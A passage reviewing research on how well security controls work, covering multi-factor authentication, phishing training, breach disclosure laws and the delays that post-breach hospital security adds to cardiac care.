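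The evidence is clearer for some individual controls. A 2023 Microsoft study of its business customers' accounts estimated that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by more than 99%. Microsoft sells multi-factor authentication, but the study measured actual account takeovers rather than compliance. Staff training did much worse when Ho and colleagues tested it in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months, and employees with training failed only 1.7% less often than those without. HIPAA requires security training, so a hospital could have complete attendance records for training that gives it almost no protection from phishing.

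Requiring organisations to report incidents has some measurable benefit. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), estimated that US state laws requiring breach notices reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. People who know about a breach can block a card or watch their accounts, but they have fewer options when a model has memorised their diagnosis.

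Security measures can also cause harm. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) studied US hospitals in the three years after a breach, when many tighten their security. Patients with a suspected heart attack waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suggest that new security procedures slowed clinicians down, although they couldn't separate the effect of those procedures from the other effects of a breach. A hospital that adds a login step to its deterioration predictor should therefore measure how long nurses take to reach an alert before and after the change.
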